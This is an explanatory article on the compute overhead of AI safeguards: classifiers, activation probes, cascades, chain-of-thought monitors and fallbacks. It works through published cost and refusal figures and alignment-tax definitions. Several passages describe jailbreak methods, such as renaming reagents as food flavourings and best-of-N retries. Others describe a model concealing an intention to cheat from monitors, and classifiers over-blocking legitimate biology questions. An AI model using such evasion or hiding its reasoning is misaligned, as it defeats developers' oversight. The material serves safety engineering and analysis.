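# The running cost of AI safeguards and its place in the cost of alignment

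## What safeguards run every time a deployed model is used?

Companies that offer large language models to the public run automatic safeguards that check what a user sends and what the model writes or does. These safeguards can stop an answer or pass the request to a different model. They use computing power, can slow answers down, and occasionally make the model less useful by blocking people who meant no harm. The recurring burden of running safeguards while a deployed model is in use is called safeguard overhead.

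A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and writes its answer one token at a time. Before release, developers train the model, a long computation that shapes its behaviour. Using the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Each version of a model is trained once, but inference happens every time someone sends a message, so even a small check becomes expensive if it has to run on every message.

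Developers design safeguards with two dangers in mind, which OpenAI distinguished when it described the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). One is misuse, in which people with bad intentions use a capable model to do harm, such as attacking computer systems. The other is misalignment, in which the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. A model is aligned to the extent that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. A model that is aligned in this sense can still be misused, because it may follow a criminal's instructions.

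Researchers use the phrase alignment tax for the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, includes extra computing and lost performance in that cost. Checks that run around a model add computing but leave the model itself unchanged, so when a system is safe only because of such checks, it is unclear whether their cost is part of the cost of alignment. OpenAI says that Astra's monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment", which suggests that the two costs should be counted separately. Yet the company runs these safeguards as a second line of defence in case alignment fails, so their cost could also be seen as a result of alignment being unfinished. The answer depends largely on what each check does.

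### The path of one request

Suppose a toxicology student uploads a lecture handout on nerve agents to a chat application and asks how the antidote works. OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini) have between them published descriptions of every step that follows, though no single product necessarily includes them all.

A classifier usually checks the request before any answer appears. This is a model that sorts material as harmful or harmless, and it is generally much smaller than the model it protects. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two of its 2026 models, that classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. If a student uploads a handout with a question, a passage in the handout could therefore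 trigger a block even if the question would have passed by itself.

Classifiers learn from examples. In the traditional method, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from the labels without seeing the policy. Anthropic generates artificial training examples from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. Either way, the classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests flagged as harmful. The trade-off is worst where harmful and harmless requests look alike. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about cybersecurity,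 where an attacker's question can closely resemble a defender's.

A larger classifier copes better with unfamiliar material, but Kramár and colleagues warn that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Much of the recent engineering effort has gone into avoiding that. When a model processes a token, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry its working representation of the text so far. Normally they have no use once the computation has moved on. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

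p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The protected model already computes x, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. Google has put probes, some more elaborate than this formula, into user-facing versions of Gemini.

Probes do worse on inputs unlike their training examples, such as very long documents. Developers therefore often arrange their checks in a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds. If the probe's score falls below the lower threshold, the request goes through, and if it rises above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack. Only requests that score in between go to a full language model for another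 check. A handout full of alarming words in a harmless setting could well be one of these.

If the checks flag the student's request, the system can block it or use a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic uses a fallback for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models. When the biology classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 5 answers it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic lists toxicology among the subjects that still cause a fallback, but promises far fewer interruptions for people learning biology. The student's request could fall into either category. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so a fallback can also affect later questions.

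A model may still decline a request that clears the classifiers. Strictly speaking, a refusal is a reply in which the model turns down a request because of how its developer trained it. A refusal and a classifier block can look much the same to outside software. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's programming interface labels both as refusals and uses a separate field to identify the classifier, if one was responsible. Their costs differ because blocking requires a separate check on all traffic, while a trained refusal requires nothing beyond the model.

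Relying on trained refusals alone would be cheaper, but people defeat them with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies so that they can reason about what is safe as they work on a request, and any tokens they spend on this use computing power. A monitor can also examine the chain of thought. Monitors are models that review another model's reasoning, actions or outputs for signs of misbehaviour.

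Monitoring matters most when a model uses tools, as Astra would if the student asked it to search the literature. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the release reports that the company monitors all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment for misalignment, "with significant compute cost". The monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can halt the task. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before work continues; in software that calls the model through the programming interface, the task stops. How much a monitor catches depends on the model being monitored, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

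Safeguards need to check the answer as it streams, because holding it back until the last token would make every user wait. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the request. It first assesses the prompt alone, then the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them. Older designs used one classifier for the input and another for the output alone. Attackers exploited this by having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which looked innocent to an output classifier that had no access to the instruction. A single flag from the exchange classifier blocks the rest of the response. If the customer has set up a fallback model, Bricken and colleagues note, the partial text stays in place and that model continues from it.

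OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner is a model that takes a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. This is slow, so in areas such as biology a small classifier first picks out the relevant content, and in some circumstances the Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously so that the user doesn't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene when it finds something unsafe, but the user may have read part of the answer by then.

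Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works. Each attempt may look unremarkable, so detection requires stored logs. For models it designates as Covered Models because of their capabilities, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems search them for patterns. Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The student's question about antidotes may therefore be checked again days after it was answered.

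### One-off and recurring costs

Before a user types anything, the developer has already paid to train the model to refuse, build the classifiers and have people attack the result (red-teaming). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final version of their system. Much of this work has to be repeated for new models and new attacks, but it counts here as a one-off cost because it does not grow with the number of requests. The computing for an exchange classifier is a running cost, since it roughly doubles when traffic doubles.

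One-off work can also reduce a safeguard's recurring burden on users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries, because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For the first two months, users got weaker answers to the blocked queries. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, produced new training data, and retrained and retested the classifier. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

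Computing is the recurring cost that developers most often quantify, and they pay it whether or not a check ever flags anything. OpenAI's stated goal is for future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger the misalignment monitors. Even then, a monitor would process every step it covers, and the developer could save that money only by switching it off.

The other recurring costs are harder to see in a computing budget. Users bear the delays and false positives. There may also be a separate charge for a fallback answer, which Anthropic bills at the rates of the model that answers. Human review takes staff time, though not always the developer's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which automated flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff deal with them. The expense of storing retained data is small compared with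 the burden that retention may place on an organisation with strict confidentiality duties. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the standard terms for these models exclude zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers, although eligible customers can get a temporary exception for internal use. A hospital or bank that cannot accept the standard terms and does not qualify for the exception has to use an older model, a loss that measurements of computing do not include.

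Published figures for the computing that safeguards use vary widely. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that its newest classifier system adds roughly 1% to computing. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning, the job of its Safety Reasoner, has reached 16% of total computing in some launches. The two percentages have different denominators, and the systems do different jobs. Anthropic's screens conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction, using a probe that rarely calls on anything larger, while OpenAI's reasons through written policies in several areas of risk.

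## How can the running cost be expressed as a single figure?

Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 16% are not comparable until both are shares of the same quantity. The alignment tax is an obvious candidate for a common measure, but most of its definitions predate the safeguards described above and cover much more than computing.

### From a delay to a percentage

Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and notes that he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano argued that someone who wants a competent AI that also tries robustly to do what they want may have to give up some competence. The tax is the amount of competence given up, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term dates the published version of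 the talk to April 2020 and lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky as further reading.

Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* expresses the cost as a delay. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's.) Yudkowsky compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He argues that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supports this mostly by analogy. NASA, for example, has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. His list of extra work includes monitoring, such as a separate AI that inspects the first one, but he treats it mainly as something to build. One item on the list,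 having a person review every major event, would also limit how fast the AI can work once it is in use.

Christiano's version, which measures the cost as lost capability, ranges between two extremes that LessWrong's entry calls No Tax and Max Tax. With No Tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With Max Tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The entry places the real figure somewhere in between, and reports that Christiano thought people could deal with it by either finding the will to accept the loss or doing research to reduce it.

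*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the same forum, disputes the lower endpoint. It points out that GPT-4 after its final training was more aligned and more useful than the raw model, which would make the tax negative. A commenter agreed that alignment and capability can advance together but objected that the runtime cost is always positive, because a model takes slightly longer when it considers the ethical consequences of an action as well as whether the action will work. The objection holds for the computing that a safeguard uses, which cannot fall below zero.

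*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax as a difference in test scores. The researchers steered models with a 4,600-word prompt made of 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, then compared the models' scores with and without it. Small models generally did worse with the prompt, while larger ones did about equally well either way, even at writing Python functions. This measure does not include the computing needed to process the extra 4,600 words, although the researchers also showed how to train the prompt's effect into the model so that the prompt is no longer needed.

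### Leike's conversion

Test scores and months of delay cannot be added together. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), Kokotajlo considered separately how well a system performs, how much it costs and how soon it can exist. His cost category combines the one-off cost of building a system with the running cost of operating it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds.

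In Leike's scheme, a performance tax is any capability lost compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw trained model into one aligned enough to release. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed a development tax of 5–20% of what GPT-3, the underlying model, had cost to develop. Aligning GPT-3 enough to release took about nine months, and by 2022 OpenAI could complete the process in three.

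Runtime safeguards fall partly into each category. Building a classifier is a development tax, and delaying a launch until it is ready is a time-to-deployment tax. Developers can exchange one tax for another, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 sooner but with weaker answers in biology. Leike counts that kind of loss as a performance tax. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose conservative safety restrictions made some legitimate uses harder.

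A classifier uses computing power even on requests it lets through, and this cost is hard to categorize. The user gets the same answer as before, so performance has not dropped, and the developer has already built the classifier. The cost fits best under the performance tax, because Leike proposes to measure that tax in inference computing. He chose this unit because it translates fairly directly into money, which matters to companies with competitors.

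Suppose an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned version scores less. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at inference to reach Z, the tax is T%. The extra computing can go to best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best one. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match one from the unaligned model, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

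Leike's next example uses a different rule without saying so. If the aligned model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, he multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%. The first example counted only the extra answer, however. By that rule the model writes three extra answers on a tenth of tasks, which makes 30%. A direct count confirms this: nine tasks with one answer and one task with four make 13 answers, where the unaligned model would have written ten. In general, best-of-n on a share f of tasks costs

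T = f × (n − 1)

The 40% figure would be right for a system that writes an ordinary answer to every task, discards the unsatisfactory tenth, and then writes four new answers to each of the tasks affected. Neither figure includes the computing needed to pick the best answer.

The two ways of counting always differ by f, so the choice hardly matters when f is tiny. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving very expensive safety measures for the few actions that could be catastrophic. It estimates that a 100-fold cost on 0.1% of actions comes to roughly 10% overall, and counting only the extra cost gives 9.9%. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the 0.1%, which could be larger. The post suggests organising work so that critical actions stay in one place. Where that is impossible, every action has to be examined, which adds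 to the cost of each one.

### A definition based on the model's weights

Leike's rule gives a way to measure the tax without explaining where it comes from. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, claims that the alignment tax had no mathematical definition and offers one. Young treats a model's activations as a point in a space with a great many dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in it. The capability directions together span a subspace, much as two arrows drawn on a tabletop span the table's surface. The alignment tax rate is

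τ = ‖P s‖²

Here s is the safety direction, a vector of length 1, and P s is its projection onto the capability subspace. The bars denote the length of the projection, so τ lies between 0 and 1. If safety is at right angles to every capability, the projection and the tax are both zero. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ equals cos² α, so an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.25.

Alignment training usually includes a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, so the activations can move only a limited distance, B. If the tax rate is τ, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At 60 degrees, that is about 87% of the gain available at a tax rate of zero.

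Squaring the length discards a sign, so τ is 1 both when the safety and capability directions are opposite and when they coincide. Each gain in safety reduces capability by an equal amount only when the directions are opposite. When they coincide, safety and capability rise together under Young's own equation, even though Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. τ therefore shows how closely safety and capability are linked, but the angle between the directions is also needed to tell whether that link is a cost.

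Young's definition covers only changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Young explains in the paper's limitations section that alignment changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations. A separate classifier changes neither, and a probe only reads the activations, so τ leaves out the computing that both use.

Other researchers do use the word alignment for methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) distinguishes training-time alignment, which changes the weights, from inference-time safety alignment. Its own method is of the second kind. A separate defender assesses each request, blocks the clearly dangerous ones and attaches safety information to the rest before the protected model reads them. The attached text would shift the model's activations but not its weights. Young's geometry might extend to that case, but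 Young's paper does not attempt it. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) has a similar name but measures how far pushing a model towards one value changes its behaviour on others.

### Adding up the computing

Safeguards that run around a model need a different kind of accounting. The formula below comes neither from Leike nor from a developer. It simply adds the running costs in computing and divides them by what the service would use without safeguards:

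safeguard overhead = (C₁ + e × C₂ + M + R) / U

- U is the unguarded cost, meaning the inference computing that the same traffic would need with no safeguards.
- C₁ is the cost of the check that sees all traffic.
- C₂ is what the second, more expensive check would cost if it also saw all traffic, and e is the share that the first check escalates to it.
- M is the cost of the monitors.
- R is the cost of the extra tokens that the model itself spends on reasoning about safety.

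Every term has to be an average over the same traffic. For instance, if a company monitors only tasks that involve tools, it has to spread that cost across all requests before adding it. Hypothetically, if an unguarded request costs 100 units, the first check costs 3, the second costs 9 but runs on a tenth of requests, monitoring averages 5, and safety reasoning averages 4, the overhead is (3 + 0.9 + 5 + 4) / 100, or 12.9%.

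The second check adds less than one unit here because it runs on so little of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues trace such cascades to 2001 work on detecting objects in images.

Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a partial test of the formula. In one of their designs, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If C₂ is 1, the two checks together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first accounts for 77% of that, the share they report. The total saving matches less closely. At 0.43, the cascade should cost 2.3 times less than running the second classifier on all traffic. They also attribute a threefold saving to an updated second classifier, so the whole system should be about seven times cheaper than the single classifier it replaced, but they report a factor of 5.4. Rounding could explain the gap, since a first classifier at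 0.4 of the second's cost, an escalated share of 12% and a 2.8-fold saving from the update would reproduce both the 77% and the 5.4.

Developers partly choose the value of e. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal attack data. They could flag so much because an escalated exchange gets a second check, and the user may never notice. A higher e therefore uses more computing but doesn't necessarily block anyone.

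When figures from different companies are compared, the choice of denominator can matter as much as any term in the sum. OpenAI's 16% is a share of total computing, which includes the safety reasoning. If the other 84% is all ordinary use of the model, the overhead on the unguarded cost, U, is 16/84, or about 19%. If some of that 84% goes to other safeguards, U is smaller and the percentage is higher. A figure also needs a date, because the percentage may change as the technology develops. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on how such costs develop, lets the tax vary with a technology's capability and treats a constant percentage as only one of many possible patterns.

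Even a complete sum would miss running costs measured in other units, such as delay and memory. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) estimates that a conventional guard model adds nearly half a second of delay and 938 megabytes of memory for a response of 10,000 tokens, and that both grow in proportion to the response's length. Its own method inserts a few special tokens into the unfinished answer and uses a probe to read the model's activations at those tokens. This takes about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes, regardless of the response's length. Human review fits the formula only if the developer first converts both computing and staff time into money.

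### Why lost usefulness needs a separate term

The harm to users whose legitimate requests fail can have a simple formula of its own:

lost usefulness = b × v

Here b is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, and v is the average value lost per block. Their product is the average loss per harmless request. If a fallback model answers, v is the difference in value between the answer the user wanted and the one they got. If nothing answers, v is the whole value of the answer, plus any time the user spends rewording the question. The flag rate that developers often publish differs from b because it is a share of all traffic and includes requests that the safeguards were right to stop.

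Computing figures can be misleading about this loss. A classifier that blocks a request before the model starts to answer saves the computing the answer would have used, and switching to a smaller fallback model saves part of it. A service that blocked every request would therefore have a very low computing bill, even though its users would get no answers.

Leike's conversion does not solve the problem, because it assumes that extra computing can restore what alignment took away. That is reasonable when a model has merely become less reliable. If each attempt independently has a probability p of producing a good answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

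1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5, two attempts raise the chance of success to 75% and four raise it to 94%. If a classifier blocks the subject outright, as it does with the toxicology student's question about nerve agents, p is 0 and the chance stays at 0 for every n. No value of T describes that loss. Leike counts restrictions like DALL·E 2's as a performance tax, but he gives no percentage for them.

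Retrying can help if the classifier reads the response and flags one draft but would pass another. However, an attacker using a best-of-N jailbreak also relies on one of many attempts getting through, so a safeguard that resists this attack well will usually leave a harmless user with little to gain from retrying.

A developer also cannot make up for blocked answers by improving others. Z is an average score, so extra computing might restore a model's chemistry average by improving its answers to the questions the classifier allows, but the people who asked the blocked questions would still get no answer. A commenter on *Three kinds of competitiveness* treated performance and cost as one measure because they can usually be traded off continuously. That works when answers get gradually worse, but not when they are blocked altogether.

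To put everything into one figure, someone therefore has to decide how much a blocked answer is worth. Suppose an unguarded request costs one cent. One safeguard adds 1% to computing and blocks four in every 1,000 harmless requests, while another adds 10% and blocks one. The second costs 0.09 cents more per request and blocks three fewer harmless requests in every 1,000, so it is better only if a block costs the user more than 30 cents. A block may cost less than that for a student who can look up the antidote in a textbook, but it costs far more for a pharmacologist who loses an afternoon's work. The developer pays for the computing and users bear most of the loss from blocks, so they may well disagree about which safeguard is cheaper.

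## How much computing do input and output classifiers add?

Anthropic has published how much computing two generations of one classifier system add, and the difference between them shows how far engineering can reduce that amount. The first generation, described in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used separate language models to classify the prompt and the answer. The researchers fine-tuned both classifiers (trained an existing model further for a narrow job) from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After every token of an answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once that estimate passed a threshold.

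An earlier prototype used classifiers fine-tuned from the same model they guarded and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Switching to Haiku, a smaller model, reduced the computing, while a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds reduced the refusals. But when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. A developer that shrinks a classifier to save computing therefore loses some protection, unless it can make up for the loss elsewhere.

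Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the system reports that classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. In a public challenge soon afterwards, 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

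### What the 23.7% measures

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. They priced those tokens at Anthropic's public rates for each model, so the estimate reflects the added computing only if Anthropic charges a similar markup on both models. They also assumed that the output classifier processes each finished answer once, although the real system checks the answer as it streams.

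Prompts made up 97% of the tokens, so the result depends mostly on how cheaply a small model can read. Let r be the classifier's price per input token as a fraction of the guarded model's, and suppose that the guarded model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. Then, leaving out the single token that the input classifier writes as its verdict,

overhead = r × (N + M) / (N + 5M)

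Here N is the length of the prompt and M the length of the answer. The classifiers only read, so the input rate applies to both, while the higher output rate applies to every token the guarded model writes. With the averages from Claude.ai, an overhead of 23.7% implies that r is about 0.27. If the answers were as long as the prompts, the same two classifiers would add only about 9%. Any published percentage therefore depends partly on what customers use the model for. A service where people paste in long documents and get short summaries will have a higher overhead than one that writes long stories from one-line requests, even if both run identical safeguards.

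### Paying more, then less

The second generation is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They developed it in three steps and reported how much computing the system used at each step, on a scale where their own version of the first-generation system used 100.

The first step replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. A Haiku-sized model now checked the answers, instead of the smaller model used in the comparison version, and the computing required rose to 150. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer is substantial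 if it earns at least half the score for detail that a model without safeguards would earn.

The second step was the cascade from the previous section's worked example, in which a small classifier escalates about 10% of traffic to the main one. The two stages use 43% of the computing that the main classifier would need to check all traffic, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Combined with a newer main classifier and a more efficient way of running it, the cascade reduced computing use from 150 to 27.8.

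The researchers turned to probes next because the small classifier, which had to read everything, accounted for 77% of the remaining computing. Even if they had stopped escalating altogether, they would have saved less than a quarter of it.

### Why a probe is nearly free

Because the guarded model has already computed the activations, a probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each of them. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (another word for its weights). They take it to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer then needs

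2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. Even a small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many as the probe. The guarded model needs about 54 billion by the same rule, so the small classifier would add around 15% to its computing and the probe about 0.0007%.

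Reading only some of the layers would save almost no computing and would make the probe worse. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe that read all layers let through the fewest attacks of any probe, around 1.4%. It did better than the small first-stage classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the main one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers.

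To get this performance, the researchers had to train the probe on its average score across 16 consecutive tokens. A probe that scores each token separately can react to a single alarming word, and in a streaming system one false alarm is enough to block the rest of an answer. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token average, so the probe needs to store only one number between tokens.

The near-zero cost covers only running the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how a particular version of a model represents information. Developers often change a model after release, for example by fine-tuning it or by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. A text classifier can be used with the new version unchanged, but a probe may need retesting or retraining. This is a one-off cost in the sense used earlier, although it may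 recur with every update.

### The production system

The third step combined the probe with an external classifier. The probe scores every exchange, and those that score above a threshold go to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and external classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone or pairing two external classifiers.

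| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 closely matches a simple calculation for cascades. In production, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe itself uses no computing, the system uses 0.055 of the computing its second stage would use on all traffic, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, the same as in the table. Removing the small classifier accounts for a factor of about 4.3, and escalating less traffic accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

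The production system refuses 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage cascade, so the last reduction in computing came with more refusals.

### From 3.5 to about 1%

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the first-generation system's cost, which was itself a fraction of the cost of running the model. If the first-generation system added 23.7%, the production system adds

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

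This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic announced. The calculation assumes that the system at 100 in the table is the one that added 23.7%, but the two are not identical. The system in the 2025 estimate used two Haiku classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the one in the table used a smaller model for outputs and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues do not state how they calculated relative cost, so the close agreement could be partly luck.

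Anthropic's 1% figure is the overhead "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", whereas the escalation and refusal rates come from the smaller Sonnet 4.5. An external classifier needs the same computing to read a text whichever model it protects, so it adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If the system adds 1% to the cost of one model, it would add about 3% for a model that costs a third as much to run, assuming the same traffic.

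The overhead is also roughly proportional to the share of traffic that the probe escalates. If the probe escalated 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the overhead would be about 2% instead of 1%. This system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most conversations look nothing like an attack involving those. The share could be much higher for hacking, because ordinary programming questions look more like attacks. So neither the 1% nor the 3.5 can be assumed to hold for a system that covers more kinds of misuse.

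### Why the refusal rates disagree

Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for first-generation classifiers. Their introduction quotes 0.38%, from Sharma and colleagues, while their comparison table lists 0.073%. They do not explain the difference, but the two numbers measure different things.

The 0.38 is an increase over what the model refused without classifiers, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of production traffic that a later version refused, under rules that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Broader rules would normally lead to more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader set of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic. The later version's threshold allowed fewer refusals, which probably outweighed the effect of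 the broader rules. Cunningham and colleagues set it to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations in the same collection.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original, which is correct if the original is 0.38%. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates may be nearly the same, because almost all traffic is harmless, but they would differ if a large share of the refused queries were real attacks.

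The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system classifies real traffic but its decisions do not reach users. A caption in the same paper attributes the refusal rates of all four systems to their first week in production, so the measurement periods are unclear. A shadow test can measure how often a system would have intervened, but not how people would have reacted, for instance by rewording a blocked question and setting off the classifier again.

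### How firm the robustness figures are

The vulnerability rates in the table are based on very few discoveries, so they are suggestive but not strong evidence that the production system is more robust than the first-generation one. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first-generation system over 695,000 queries, two in the exchange classifier over 226,000, five in the cascade over 569,000, and one in the production system over 198,000. If the production system were as vulnerable as the first-generation one, red-teamers would find an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time.

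Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first-generation rate. The ranking among the three is much less certain than this pooled result, especially because Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two. All the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the rates don't measure protection against other misuse.

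Still, none of the rates suggests that the system became weaker as the added computing fell from 150 to 3.5. Much of the original added computing appears to have come from how the checks were arranged, and the researchers could remove it without any loss of protection that their tests could detect.

### Reusing more of the model's work

A classifier can also reuse the guarded model's computation by sharing its earlier layers and retraining only a copy of the final ones. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with probes. Because the model has already computed the shared layers, the classifier adds only the computation for its own final layers. The model keeps its original final layers and answers as before.

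They tested both methods on prompts about biological weapons, using Claude 3 Sonnet models. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of several sizes, which used between 0.6% and 25% as much computing as the guarded model. Retraining a single layer was enough to slightly outperform the 25% classifier. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The better probes performed between the classifiers that used 2% and 9%.

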